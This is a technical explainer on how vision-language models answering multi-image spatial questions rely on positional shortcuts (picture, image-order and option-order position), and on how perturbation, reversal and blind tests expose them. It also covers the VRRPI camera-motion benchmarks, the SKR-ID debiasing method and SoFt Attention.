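# Positional shortcuts and causal grounding in vision-language models that reason about space across several images

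## Spatial questions over several images and the shortcuts they allow

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. Most current ones accept several images at once, so a user can photograph a room from two corners and ask whether the chair is left of the door for someone at the window, or how the camera moved between the shots. *LenGuard-GPC* (2026), a paper on training for this kind of task, points out that a model has to relate objects across the images to answer such questions. On the *MultiView-Bench* test set (July 2026), newer models used multiple views better than older ones, but they still had trouble working out from them how objects were related in a three-dimensional space with fixed axes.

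A model can answer a spatial question correctly without working out the geometry. Objects higher up in a photograph tend to be farther away, so a model can often answer questions about distance by picking the higher object, without estimating distance at all. A positional shortcut is a rule like this one, which answers a spatial question from a position (in the picture, in the sequence of images or in the list of answer options) that only correlates with the true geometry. Researchers look for these shortcuts by changing the input in a controlled way and comparing the answers.

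### How several images reach the model

A language model works on tokens, each stored as a list of numbers. Text tokens are words or pieces of words, and images have to be turned into tokens too. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on an open model that Meta released in October 2026, describes an image encoder that cuts a picture of 448 × 448 pixels into 1,024 square patches, 14 pixels on a side, and computes a vector for each. Merging every 2 × 2 block of patches then leaves 256 visual tokens, each covering 28 × 28 pixels. A cup 60 pixels wide spans three or four of them. Larger pictures get more tokens, up to 4,096.

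A set of patches has no layout of its own, so the encoder gives each patch a position code that marks where it lies. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from 2025, uses a rotary code among others, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A transformer decides how much one patch draws on another (its attention) by comparing vectors. The rotary code turns those vectors through angles proportional to each patch's row and column, so the result depends on the offset between the two patches. InternVL3, another open family, instead adds a learned vector for each cell of the grid. The language model has its own position codes, which Qwen3-VL splits into time, height and width, while InternVL3 numbers the tokens in sequence. Information about left and right can therefore enter the model through the patches' contents, the encoder's position code, or the numbering and order of tokens in the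 language model. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, edited these routes separately.

*TestHallVQA* (2026) reports that the image encoder in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL processes each image separately and restarts the position code for each one. The encoder therefore cannot match a cup in one picture to the same cup in another, or detect which picture came first. The language model, which receives text and images as a single sequence of tokens, has to do most of that work.

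Most language models process that sequence with causal attention, in which a token can use only earlier tokens. (This is unrelated to causal grounding, defined below.) Tokens from the second image can therefore use information from the first, but not the reverse, so swapping the two images changes the computation even when the answer should stay the same. Some designs relax this rule within an image. The model in *PACE* (2026) lets patches of the same image attend to each other in both directions and keeps the one-way order for text.

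### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

After pretraining on very large collections of text and images, both Qwen3-VL and Muse Glimmer go through supervised fine-tuning, distillation from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply questions with target answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the target more probable given the tokens and images before it. The penalty for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, regardless of how the model arrived at that probability. If 70% of the training questions about cups and bowls have the answer "left", the model can lower its penalty by favouring "left" on all of them, whatever the pictures show.

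Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its answers instead of on target text. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the model produces several answers to the same question and a checker scores them. The average score serves as the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need the second network that an earlier method trained to estimate one. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a form in which an answer's advantage is essentially its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the update makes the right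 answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards give no training signal. A right answer that came from a shortcut gets the same +1.73 as one that came from the geometry. *LenGuard-GPC* lists superficial guessing among the habits that rewarding only the final answer may encourage.

### Two cameras across a table

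A cup and a bowl sit side by side on a table, with the cup at the western end. Camera 1 faces north from the south side of the table, and Camera 2 faces south from the north side. The cup is left of the bowl in the first picture and right of it in the second, although nothing on the table has moved. Left and right depend on a reference frame, the viewpoint from which someone judges them.

A question might ask whether the cup is to the left or right of the bowl as seen from the second camera. If both objects are clearly visible in the second picture, a model can properly answer by comparing their horizontal positions in that picture alone. But if a cereal box hides the bowl from the second camera, the model has to establish that the same cup appears in both pictures and infer from the background (a window behind the cup in one, a stove in the other) how the cameras are placed relative to each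 other before it can work out where the bowl would be in the second view.

The last step has a simple form if one ignores perspective. Let R be the distance by which the cup lies to the right of the bowl as judged from camera 1, negative here because it lies to the left. Let D be the distance by which the cup lies farther from camera 1 than the bowl. If camera 2 points at an angle θ anticlockwise from camera 1, seen from above, then from camera 2 the cup lies to the right of the bowl by

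R cos θ + D sin θ.

When θ is small, this stays close to R. At 90° it is D, so only depth matters, not the left-right order in the first picture. At 180° it is −R, and the left-right order reverses.

A model can answer without estimating θ by following one of several simple rules. It could copy the order from the first picture, which gives "left". This is wrong here but would be right for most pairs of cameras standing next to each other. It could instead reverse the order from the first picture whenever the question concerns the second camera, which gives "right". This rule would never fail on a dataset in which the cameras always face each other, so accuracy on that dataset could not distinguish it from spatial reasoning. Choosing option B would also give the correct answer if that option is "right".

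### Position in the picture, in the sequence and in the option list

These rules use different kinds of position, so a tester has to change each kind differently. Mirroring the image or moving an object changes the object's position in the picture, meaning its row and column. Reordering the images changes an image's position in the sequence, and reordering the options changes an answer's position in the option list.

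An object's column and row in an image are often legitimate evidence. The column, for example, should decide a left-right question asked from the viewpoint of the camera that took the picture. An image's position in the sequence is legitimate evidence when the question refers to "the second image". For this reason, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, had to exclude 52 of 70 items from one multi-image benchmark before they could test whether order matters. An answer's position in the option list is not evidence of where anything is.

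The order of the answer options and the order of the images both affect models' answers. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) reported that the accuracy of OpenFlamingo, an early open model, ranged from 30% to 38% on the BLINK benchmark depending on how the images were shuffled, on questions where image order was irrelevant. In May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 newer models with six orderings per question and counted a question as flipped if any ordering changed the answer. Gemini-Pro 3.1 flipped on 11% of questions when the options were reordered and 10% when the images were. The corresponding rates were 9% and 15% for ChatGPT 5.5, 13% and 13% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 67% and 58% for Qwen3.5-VL 2B, a small open model. The questions came from general, medical and mathematical benchmarks, so these rates do not measure how often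 order changes answers to spatial questions.

Option-order bias, a preference for an answer because of its place in the list, can be partly corrected with little effort. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested seven models from four families, taking each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, without any written reasoning. Reversing the list changed between 3.5% and 36% of answers on most datasets, and 30–45% on MMMU, whose questions have up to nine options and often several images. The correction is to rotate the list until every option has stood in every place, and average the log-probabilities. Suppose the score of option i in place j is c(i) + b(j), where c reflects the content and b the place. Averaging over all rotations gives every option the same mean of b, so only the differences in c remain. Real scores do not follow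 this sum exactly, so some bias can remain. For Qwen3-VL-2B on CV-Bench, which includes spatial questions, averaging cut the share of answers that changed on reversal from 13% to 2%. For the same model on the satellite-image set EuroSAT, the share fell only from 36% to 29%.

### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning predates vision-language models, and one standard example of it involves position. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, it fell to random guessing because it had learned the locations.

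At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by location. Nothing in the data indicates that shape is the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that work on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. Which rule a network learns also depends on its architecture. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, so it could not have learned the shortcut of going by location.

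### Causal grounding as a response to intervention

The star-and-moon experiment exposed the shortcut by intervening on location and leaving shape alone. The same idea yields a definition. Let x be an input (images, question and options), f(x) the model's answer, and g a change to the input with a known effect h on the correct answer. Mirroring a photograph exchanges "left" and "right"; repainting the wall behind the table leaves both as they are. A causally grounded model satisfies

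f(g(x)) = h(f(x)).

A causally grounded model changes its answer to match the truth when the relevant scene geometry changes, and otherwise keeps the same answer. A perturbation test compares a model's answers before and after such a change.

Liu and colleagues state the matching condition for correct answers. If a(x) is the correct answer to x, then a(g(x)) = h(a(x)) must hold for every x in a declared domain. Choosing the domain takes care. For mirroring, for instance, they exclude questions about reading text, since mirrored writing is a different problem. In the table example, a tester would have to mirror both photographs, because mirroring only one usually produces a pair that could not have come from a single room.

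A model that is always right satisfies the equation, since f(g(x)) = a(g(x)) = h(a(x)) = h(f(x)). But a model that always confuses left and right can satisfy it too, because its answer also swaps whenever the correct answer does. Liu and colleagues therefore sort each pair of answers into one of four groups: both correct, only the original correct, only the transformed correct, or neither correct.

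For some changes, no function h maps the old answer to the new one. If camera 2 moves from the far side of the table to the eastern side, θ changes from 180° to 90°, and the new answer depends on D, which the old answer does not contain. The tester then has to work out both correct answers from the scene and check each of the model's answers against the matching one.

### Invariance, reversal and blind tests

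The equation becomes an invariance test, f(g(x)) = f(x), if h leaves every answer unchanged, and a reversal test if h swaps opposites. Both tests have precursors in work on text. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed behavioural testing from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy*. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises it, their invariance test applies changes that should leave the prediction unchanged, and their directional expectation test applies changes that should move it in a certain way. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) added a causal interpretation, in which the two inputs are versions of one case that differ by an intervention on a single factor.

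Passing an invariance test proves little by itself. A model that always answers "left" passes every such test, and a model that relies on a shortcut passes whenever the edit leaves that shortcut intact. For example, recolouring the tablecloth doesn't affect a rule based on which object is higher up. A failed test also needs checking, because some models give different answers to the same input. Paruchuri and colleagues ran the same ordering six times and subtracted the resulting flip rate from the flip rate under reordering. A substantial difference remained in the Gemini models they checked this way.

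A reversal test can detect a model that gives the same answer whatever the image shows. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 687 pairs of single images, in which a small edit changes the correct answer to a fixed question. It measured how many pairs a model solved on both sides and, among pairs with at least one side right, how often the model repeated its answer. On the spatial pairs, GPT-5.5 solved 68.0% and repeated its answer on 7.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.7% and repeated its answer on 20.3%. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 6.7% and repeated its answer on 53.6%. Both measures are needed because a model can change its answer without getting both sides right. Kimi K2.6 repeated its answer on only 2.4% of pairs but solved just 41.6%; its answers changed with the image or came out empty, which doesn't count as repetition either. Guessing at random between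 two options would reverse the answer half the time and get both sides right a quarter of the time.

A shortcut can pass a reversal test if the edit that reverses the correct answer also reverses the cue the shortcut uses. If both photographs of the table are mirrored, the rule "copy the order from the first picture" switches its answer as required, even though it ignores camera 2. Ruling out a suspected shortcut takes a counter-heuristic example, an item on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The copying rule fails when the cameras face each other, and the reversing rule fails when they stand side by side. Such examples are still evidence only about behaviour, and Zhu and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism inside the model.

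The blind test removes the images or replaces them with uninformative ones. No correct spatial answer remains, so there is no h to compare against, but the equation still limits what a blind model can do. If two scenes have the same question but opposite correct answers, replacing their images with grey rectangles makes the two inputs identical. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can then be right on at most one of them, so its blind accuracy cannot exceed 50% on a benchmark made entirely of such pairs. A blind score clearly above chance means that the questions or options reveal some of the answers.

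Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, ran this test on thirteen spatial benchmarks, where guessing would score 38.8% on average. With grey images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.6%, and seven of eight reasoning models built on it in 2025 scored between 41% and 44.5%. Those seven beat guessing, but only modestly. Vision-G1, the highest at 44.5%, reached 63.3% with the real images. Accuracy without images can look much more substantial outside spatial reasoning. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six general and medical benchmarks, and found that accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy that images added, though guessing would account for part of the accuracy without images.

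Kancheti and colleagues also added the option "cannot determine from the image", which is the correct choice when the image is a grey rectangle. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time when it answered directly and 43% when the prompt asked for reasoning first. GThinker-7B, one of the reasoning models, chose it 5.6% of the time. This shows that GThinker readily answers without evidence, but not whether it uses the evidence when there is some. A blind score at chance does not settle that question either, since a model that always takes the higher object to be the farther one would also score at chance if it could not see which object was higher.

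## Judging camera movement from two photographs

Swapping two photographs reverses the correct answer to the question of how the camera moved between them, so the swap can serve as a reversal test. *Lost in Space?* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, January 2026) presents VRRPI-Bench (visual reasoning relative pose identification), a benchmark built on this question. Each item shows two frames of an indoor scene and offers two descriptions of the camera's path from the first to the second: "Move left while yawing right" and "Move right while yawing left". Yawing means turning about a vertical axis, as a person does when shaking their head.

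The frames come from 7 Scenes and ScanNet, two indoor video datasets that record the camera's position for each frame and the distance to the surface at each pixel. Deng and colleagues took the point at the centre of one frame, located it in the room, and computed where it would appear in another frame. They kept the pair if the point landed within 300 pixels of its original position (most frames are 640 pixels wide) and the lines from the point to the two cameras formed an angle in one of four narrow bands, starting at 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. This gave 1,513 pairs, 564 of them in the 15° band and 186 in the 60° band.

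Two options are enough because keeping an object in the centre ties the turn to the movement. Suppose the first camera is at distance D₁ from the object, the second is at D₂ and further left, and the angle between them, seen from the object, is τ. The camera has moved left by D₂ sin τ and has to turn right by τ to face the object. On the way back it moves right by D₁ sin τ and turns left by τ. The return trip therefore always has the opposite answer, even if the camera also came closer or backed away. (The 300-pixel tolerance makes this approximate.)

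### Near things shift one way and far things the other

If a camera moves 0.5 m to the left and turns to keep an object 2 m away in the centre, it turns arctan(0.5/2), or 14°, to the right, slightly less than in the benchmark's narrowest band. Other points on the centre line of the first picture move off centre. Seen from the new position, a point that was 1 m away lies arctan(0.5/1) = 26.6° to the right of the old viewing direction, so after the 14° turn it appears 12.5° to the right of centre. A point that was 4 m away lies only 7.1° to the right of the old direction, so it appears 6.9° to the left of centre. In a picture 640 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, the near point shifts 123 pixels to the right and the far point 67 pixels to the left.

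Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Left Is Right?*, derived the rates of these shifts for small motions. Near the centre of the picture, a camera moving left at speed T shifts a point at depth Z to the right at rate T/Z. A camera turning right at rate ω shifts every point to the left at rate ω, whatever its depth. A camera that does both produces a shift to the right of

T/Z − ω.

Holding an object at depth D still requires ω = T/D. Anything nearer than D then drifts right and anything farther drifts left.

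No rule based on a single shift can therefore answer the question. The rule "the camera moved the opposite way to the objects" is right for the point at 1 m but wrong for the point at 4 m, and the opposite rule is right only for the point at 4 m. Comparing the shifts of two points at different depths works, because ω cancels and leaves a difference of T(1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂). If near things have shifted right relative to far things, the camera moved left. To use this, a model has to match at least two points across the pictures and judge which is nearer. It could also look at the central object, since a camera that has moved left sees more of the object's left side.

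If everything in view is at about the same depth, it all shifts by about the same amount between the two photographs, so turning the camera looks much like moving it sideways. *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) reports that video models often confused the two when something in the clip was moving prominently.

### Scores of people, matching software and models

Deng and colleagues scored the answers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "left" and "right". Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For "left", precision is the share of the model's "left" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true "left" cases that the model identifies. Random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5.

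Twenty-five graduate students answered 40 of the questions and scored 0.91. LoFTR, a neural network that matches points between two pictures, scored 0.99 on 7 Scenes and 0.92 on ScanNet when a standard procedure computed the camera's motion from its matches. The pictures evidently contain enough information. GPT-5 scored 0.66 on 7 Scenes and 0.64 on ScanNet, and none of the other fourteen vision-language models averaged above 0.51 on either dataset. GPT-5 got 98% on questions about where things were in a single picture, so its failures don't come from confusion about the words "left" and "right".

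GPT-5 compares better with SIFT, a 2004 method that matches distinctive points. SIFT scored 0.89 on 7 Scenes but only 0.63 on ScanNet, and in ScanNet's 60° band it scored 0.57 against GPT-5's 0.66. LoFTR's score also fell there, to 0.82. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Relative Camera Pose Estimation via Learned Ranking and Verification* that matching methods in general are very accurate with reliable matches but get worse when the viewpoint changes a lot or the pictures share little. The students did slightly better at 60° (0.92) than at 15° (0.88). Deng and colleagues attribute this to people using the layout of the whole scene, but forty questions spread over four bands are too few to establish that.

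### Exchanging the two photographs

For the reversal test, Deng and colleagues sampled 300 pairs, swapped the two pictures in each and left the text unchanged. They counted a model as consistent on a pair if its answer reversed, whether or not either answer was correct. GPT-5 had the highest consistency, 59.7%. Most models were around or below the 50% that coin flipping would give. The standard error with 300 pairs is about 3 percentage points, so GPT-5 was above chance, though not by much.

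GPT-5 changed its answer on 59.7% of pairs when the two photographs were exchanged, and repeated it on the other 40%. A repeated answer is right in exactly one of the two orders. If GPT-5's accuracy was about 65% in both orders, it was therefore right both times on roughly 45% of pairs and wrong both times on roughly 15%.

The models could keep track of which picture came first, as they correctly reported the order of a dog picture and a cat picture in an earlier check. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a different kind of swap, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, had little effect on accuracy.

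### One motion at a time

Deng and colleagues built a second set, VRRPI-Diag, to separate the motions that VRRPI-Bench combines. A camera can move sideways, vertically, or forwards and backwards, and it can yaw, pitch (tilt up or down) or roll (turn about the viewing axis, like a steering wheel). Each of the 891 pairs in VRRPI-Diag has one large motion and five small ones. A yaw pair, for instance, has a yaw of more than 15°, with pitch below 5°, roll below 3° and no movement of more than 15 cm in any direction.

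GPT-5 was almost perfect on yaw and pitch (0.99 each) and did well on forward-backward movement (0.94), sideways movement (0.91) and vertical movement (0.83, on only 29 pairs), but it scored 0.47 on roll. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.87 or more on everything except roll, where its 0.57 was the best of the fifteen models.

These results are consistent with a model that judges camera movement from the overall shift of the picture. When the camera only yaws or only moves sideways, the whole picture shifts one way, and the model can answer correctly by assuming the camera went the opposite way. In VRRPI-Bench, the two motions shift the picture in opposite directions, so this rule stops working, and GPT-5's score drops to about 0.65. Roll moves the top of the picture one way and the bottom the other, so there is no overall shift to use. Confusing clockwise with counterclockwise would not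 explain the roll scores, because a model that consistently reversed the two would score near 0.

Deng and colleagues go further and conclude that models fail on both motions tied to the viewing axis, roll and forward-backward movement. Their results support this for some weaker models but not for GPT-5, which did better on forward-backward movement than on sideways movement. An object looks larger in the picture as the camera approaches it, which is also an easy cue to follow.

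Even when the prompt said how an object had shifted between the two pictures, most models failed to work out that the camera had moved the opposite way. GPT-5 became nearly perfect once the prompt also explained that the two directions are opposite, but the question then mostly tested reading comprehension.

### A preference for "right" or for the second option

In *They Can See It but Not Say It* (November 2026), Wang, Deng and colleagues examined which answers models give on VRRPI-Bench, as well as how many are correct. They tested three open models: LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 2024, Qwen3-VL-8B from 2025, and VST-7B-RL, which its developers trained specifically for spatial perception. They prompted the models to answer directly, without reasoning. "Left" was the correct answer for half the pairs and "right" for the other half.

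Each model answered the questions three times: in their original form, with "move left" listed before "move right"; with the options swapped; and with the pictures swapped. The table gives the percentage of "move right" answers.

| Model | Original | Options exchanged | Pictures exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 89.4 | 69.2 | 86.1 |
| VST-RL | 86.1 | 86.1 | 81.5 |

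In the original run, "right" was the second option, so a bias toward "right" could not be told apart from a bias toward the second option. Swapping the options separates the two. After the swap, LLaVA-OneVision switched entirely to "left", so it was selecting the second option regardless of content. VST-RL answered "right" exactly as often as before, so its bias was toward the direction. Qwen3-VL had both biases. Averaged over the two option orders, it answered "right" 79% of the time, 29 points more than a balanced model would, and listing an answer second raised its share by about 10 points.

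Wang and colleagues also added a third option, "Neither of them", to check whether the forced choice was causing the imbalance. No model chose it on more than 5% of pairs. LLaVA-OneVision kept choosing the second option even though it was no longer the last. VST-RL also became sensitive to order, and its share of "right" answers fell from 93% to 75% when the options swapped places.

A perfect model would answer "right" half the time in either picture order, so a stable percentage after the pictures are exchanged is not in itself a failure. But the percentages limit how many answers can have reversed, because every reversal includes a "left" answer in one of the two runs. Qwen3-VL answered "left" on 10.6% of pairs in the original run and 13.9% after the exchange, so at most 24.5% of its answers can have reversed. The limit is 32.2% for VST-RL and zero for LLaVA-OneVision. All three are well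 below the 50% expected from coin flipping.

### What macro-F1 gives a constant answer

Suppose a model always answers "right" on a balanced set. Its recall for "right" is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so

F1(right) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.

A model that always answers "right" finds none of the "left" cases, so its F1(left) is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.33, although its accuracy is 50%. Its consistency is zero because it never reverses its answer when the two pictures are swapped. Coin flipping has the same accuracy but scores about 0.5 on macro-F1 and 50% on consistency. A macro-F1 somewhat below 0.5 therefore usually means that a model favors one answer, and seldom that it detects the movement but reports it backwards.

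LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.35 in the January tests, close to what a model would score by always giving the same direction. The options were shuffled between questions, so a model that always chose the second option would have given both directions about equally often and scored around 0.5. LLaVA-OneVision was therefore probably favouring a direction in January, when the prompt asked for reasoning first, whereas it favoured a position in the list under November's direct prompt. The form of a bias may change with the prompt.

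### Retraining a model on its own balanced guesses

Wang and colleagues argue that the models contain more knowledge about camera movement than their answers show. Their remedy, SKR-ID (self knowledge re-expression with iterative debiasing), trains a model on labels it produces itself. The training data consist only of random, unannotated pairs of ScanNet frames that do not overlap with VRRPI-Bench.

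The procedure starts with an easier question, which prompts the model to find an object that appears in both pictures and decide whether it moved left or right. The answer gives a provisional label for the camera's movement. For LLaVA-OneVision, this raised macro-F1 on the benchmark from 35 to 49 (out of 100), with an accuracy of 51.8%, so the labels were more balanced than the direct answers but barely better than guesses. VST-RL, whose answers were less imbalanced, got its first labels from the direct question.

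Next, the researchers replace the model's last layer, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, with a small classification head that outputs one number between 0 and 1 for the direction of movement. They train this head and small adapters in the model's attention layers on the provisional labels. The input is now the direct question, without the hint about objects.

The trained model then scores all the unlabelled pairs, and the ranking of those scores determines the new labels. Suppose four pairs get 0.62, 0.70, 0.81 and 0.90, with higher scores meaning "right". A fixed threshold of 0.5 would label all four "right" and preserve the bias. SKR-ID instead puts the threshold at the median, because leftward and rightward movements should be about equally common in a large random sample. The lower two pairs therefore become "left" and the upper two "right". Training then restarts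 from the original model with the new labels, and the cycle runs up to five times.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 35.0 → 58.0 | 50.4 → 58.1 | 50.4 → 60.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 39.5 → 53.8 | 48.1 → 55.8 | 49.4 → 57.7 |
| VST-RL | 45.4 → 53.7 | 46.6 → 54.1 | 46.6 → 57.3 |

Much of the gain in macro-F1 comes from the models dividing their answers more evenly between "left" and "right". Random guessing scored 50.3 in the same evaluation, so LLaVA-OneVision could have gained 15 of its 23 points by answering at random. Accuracy rose by less than 8 points in each model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen "right" pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "left" pair. It rose to between 57% and 60%, where 50% means no information. Changing the decision threshold doesn't affect AUROC, so this rise is evidence that the adapted models' scores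 carry some information about the movement.

The controls on LLaVA-OneVision support the same conclusion. When the first labels were random but balanced, the full procedure reached a macro-F1 of only 50.8, so balancing the labels didn't help when they carried no information. When the first labels came from the direct question, the model ended up giving the same answer every time and scored 33.3. One round of training on labels from the object prompt gave a macro-F1 of 53.2 and an AUROC of 59.3%. The later rounds, which used the median threshold, raised macro-F1 by another 5 points but AUROC by only 1, so they mainly corrected the balance between the model's answers.

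Another control is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues applied a median threshold to three kinds of score from the unadapted models, got macro-F1 between 32 and 49, and concluded that balancing the output is not enough. But if a threshold splits a balanced test set exactly in half, macro-F1 equals accuracy, and an accuracy of 32% would mean that the scores ranked the pairs backwards far more consistently than chance would explain. More likely, the answers stayed unbalanced because many scores were tied or because the threshold was set on other pairs.

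It is unclear how much information about movement the models encode but don't reflect in their answers. *Which Way Did It Move?* (May 2026) found a wide gap in video models. A simple classifier could read the direction of motion in synthetic clips from the internal state of all nine models with 75–98% accuracy, but seven of them answered multiple-choice questions at close to the guessing rate. The gap looks smaller for camera movement between photographs. A linear classifier on the unmodified LLaVA-OneVision's internal state reached an AUROC of 60.5%, about the same as the full method, though it was trained only on the model's own noisy labels.

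### Balanced answers and grounded answers

Balanced answers alone do not establish causal grounding, because coin flips would also produce them. The adapted models do better than chance, but it is unclear what they respond to. For LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL, the first labels came from how an object shifted in the picture, and that shift has the wrong sign whenever the object is beyond the point the camera keeps centred. The classification head may have learned to detect this shift more reliably without learning to compare depths.

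Wang and colleagues tested swapping the two pictures only on the unadapted models, though testing the adapted ones was an obvious next step. The adapted Qwen3-VL still split its answers 29 to 71. If it kept that split after a swap, it could reverse its answer on at most 59% of pairs, by the same reasoning as before.

High consistency would not show how a model judges camera movement either. A developer could compute the head's score for both picture orders and answer according to which is higher. Swapping the pictures would then always reverse the answer, and the answers would be perfectly balanced over the two orders, even if the score depended only on which picture was brighter. A model that relied on the shift of a single object would also be consistent. To build a counter-heuristic example for that rule, a tester could render a scene from two camera positions, then render it again from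 the same positions with the most conspicuous object moved from in front of the centred point to behind it. The correct answer would stay the same, but the object's shift between the pictures would change direction.

### Newer models

These VRRPI-Bench scores are all for models from 2025 or earlier, and the later evidence comes from related tasks. In a very small test, *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (March 2026) showed GPT-5.2 pictures of an object before and after a 15° turn. The model got only the turn to the right correct, but it also answered "right" for the turn to the left, so its one success may reflect a bias towards that word.

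GPT-6 Astra is much stronger. In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested models and people on camera movement in video clips, using a mix of yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Astra got 86% right on yaw, 80% on sideways movement and 84% on roll, compared with 70%, 80% and 89% for people. Roll is therefore no longer a weakness of every model. Claude Opus 4.8 got 51%, 56% and 62% on the same three motions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got between 60% and 64%. A clip is easier to follow than two photographs taken far apart, because each frame differs only slightly from the one before. Playing the clips backwards would have provided a reversal test, but the study reports only accuracy.

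*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier systems on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. The benchmarks did not include VRRPI-Bench, but on three-dimensional and multi-view reasoning Astra scored 89.6, compared with 94.1 for people and 77.2 for the next best model. Other multi-view tasks remain hard for it. *Same Space or Not* (2026) gave models four views of a scene and asked which one contradicted the others. GPT-6 Astra Pro answered correctly 39.7% of the time, while people did so 83.3% of the time. The standard Astra model found 92% of the contradictions in which objects had changed places, but only 7% of those in which an object had turned.

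## The order in which images are given

For many questions about several images, the order of the images carries no information. For example, the number of chairs in a kitchen is the same whichever of two views comes first. Reordering the images in such a question is an invariance test. A model that fails it has an image-order bias, which means its answer depends partly on each image's position in the prompt. Order does matter in questions about camera movement, where swapping the two photographs should reverse the answer.

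### What changes when an image moves

Suppose a prompt contains the photograph from camera 1, then the one from camera 2, then the question. Each layer of the language model updates the vector of token i using a weighted sum over tokens j,

Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with j ≤ i,

where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The condition j ≤ i is causal attention. For the cup's tokens in the second photograph, the sum covers both photographs; for those in the first, it covers only that photograph and any text before it.

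After a swap, the same picture of a cup therefore has a different internal representation. The question's tokens come last and can use everything before them, so they are computed from different representations too. With ten images, the model represents the first without any information from the others and the last with information from the other nine.

An image's position code also changes with its place in the order. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* treats both mechanisms as sources of order information, but its remedy does not change the position codes, because a model needs them to follow a video.

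The one-way rule can also apply within a single image. According to *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), Qwen3-VL applies causal attention to the patches of an image, while Gemma-3, an open model from Google, lets patches of the same image attend to each other in both directions. The restriction probably matters less within an image than between images, because Qwen3-VL's image encoder has already combined information within each image but not between them.

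### Accuracy at each place in the sequence

Most multi-image benchmarks require one answer about the whole set, which makes it hard to tell which image a model got wrong. In Position-wise Question Answering, introduced in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* in 2025, the model answers the same question about every image and lists its answers. A typical question is how many cats there are in each of ten photographs, and a correct reply might begin "3, 2, 0". The researchers built the test from VQAv2, a large set of questions about single photographs, by grouping photographs that shared a question. They used sets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 images and shuffled each set four times so that difficult photographs would not cluster at one position.

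Most of the open models did best on the last images. With ten images, OpenFlamingo answered 51.8% correctly for the first and 59.7% for the last. With twenty, the figures were 36.8% and 50.2%. Random guessing would have given 34.5%, so the model had nearly stopped using the first image. GPT-4o's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, lowest for images in the middle. Earlier work had found the same shape when language models read long series of text documents. These results are for models from 2023 and 2024.

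The list format makes the results somewhat harder to interpret, because a model has to match each answer to the right image as well as recognise what the image shows. A model that lost count halfway through twenty images would be less accurate on the later ones even if it recognised everything.

To find the cause, the researchers tested one variant in which each image could attend only to itself and another in which each image could attend to all the others. Both variants kept the position codes but flattened the curves, which points to causal attention between images as the main source of the bias. Both also lowered accuracy, especially the variant that isolated the images. A model that guesses also has a flat curve, so some of the flattening may have come from the loss of accuracy.

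### SoFt Attention

The remedy, SoFt Attention, mixes the two kinds of attention without retraining the model:

H = [softmax(QKᵀ/√d) ⊙ M] V, where M = (1 − σ) M_causal + σ M_bidirectional.

The softmax term is the table of attention weights, computed from the tokens' query and key vectors Q and K, which have length d. V holds the vectors to be summed, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Each mask M is 1 where one token may use another and 0 where it may not. Both masks allow an image to use earlier images, so those entries stay at 1, but only the bidirectional mask allows it to use later images, so those entries become σ.

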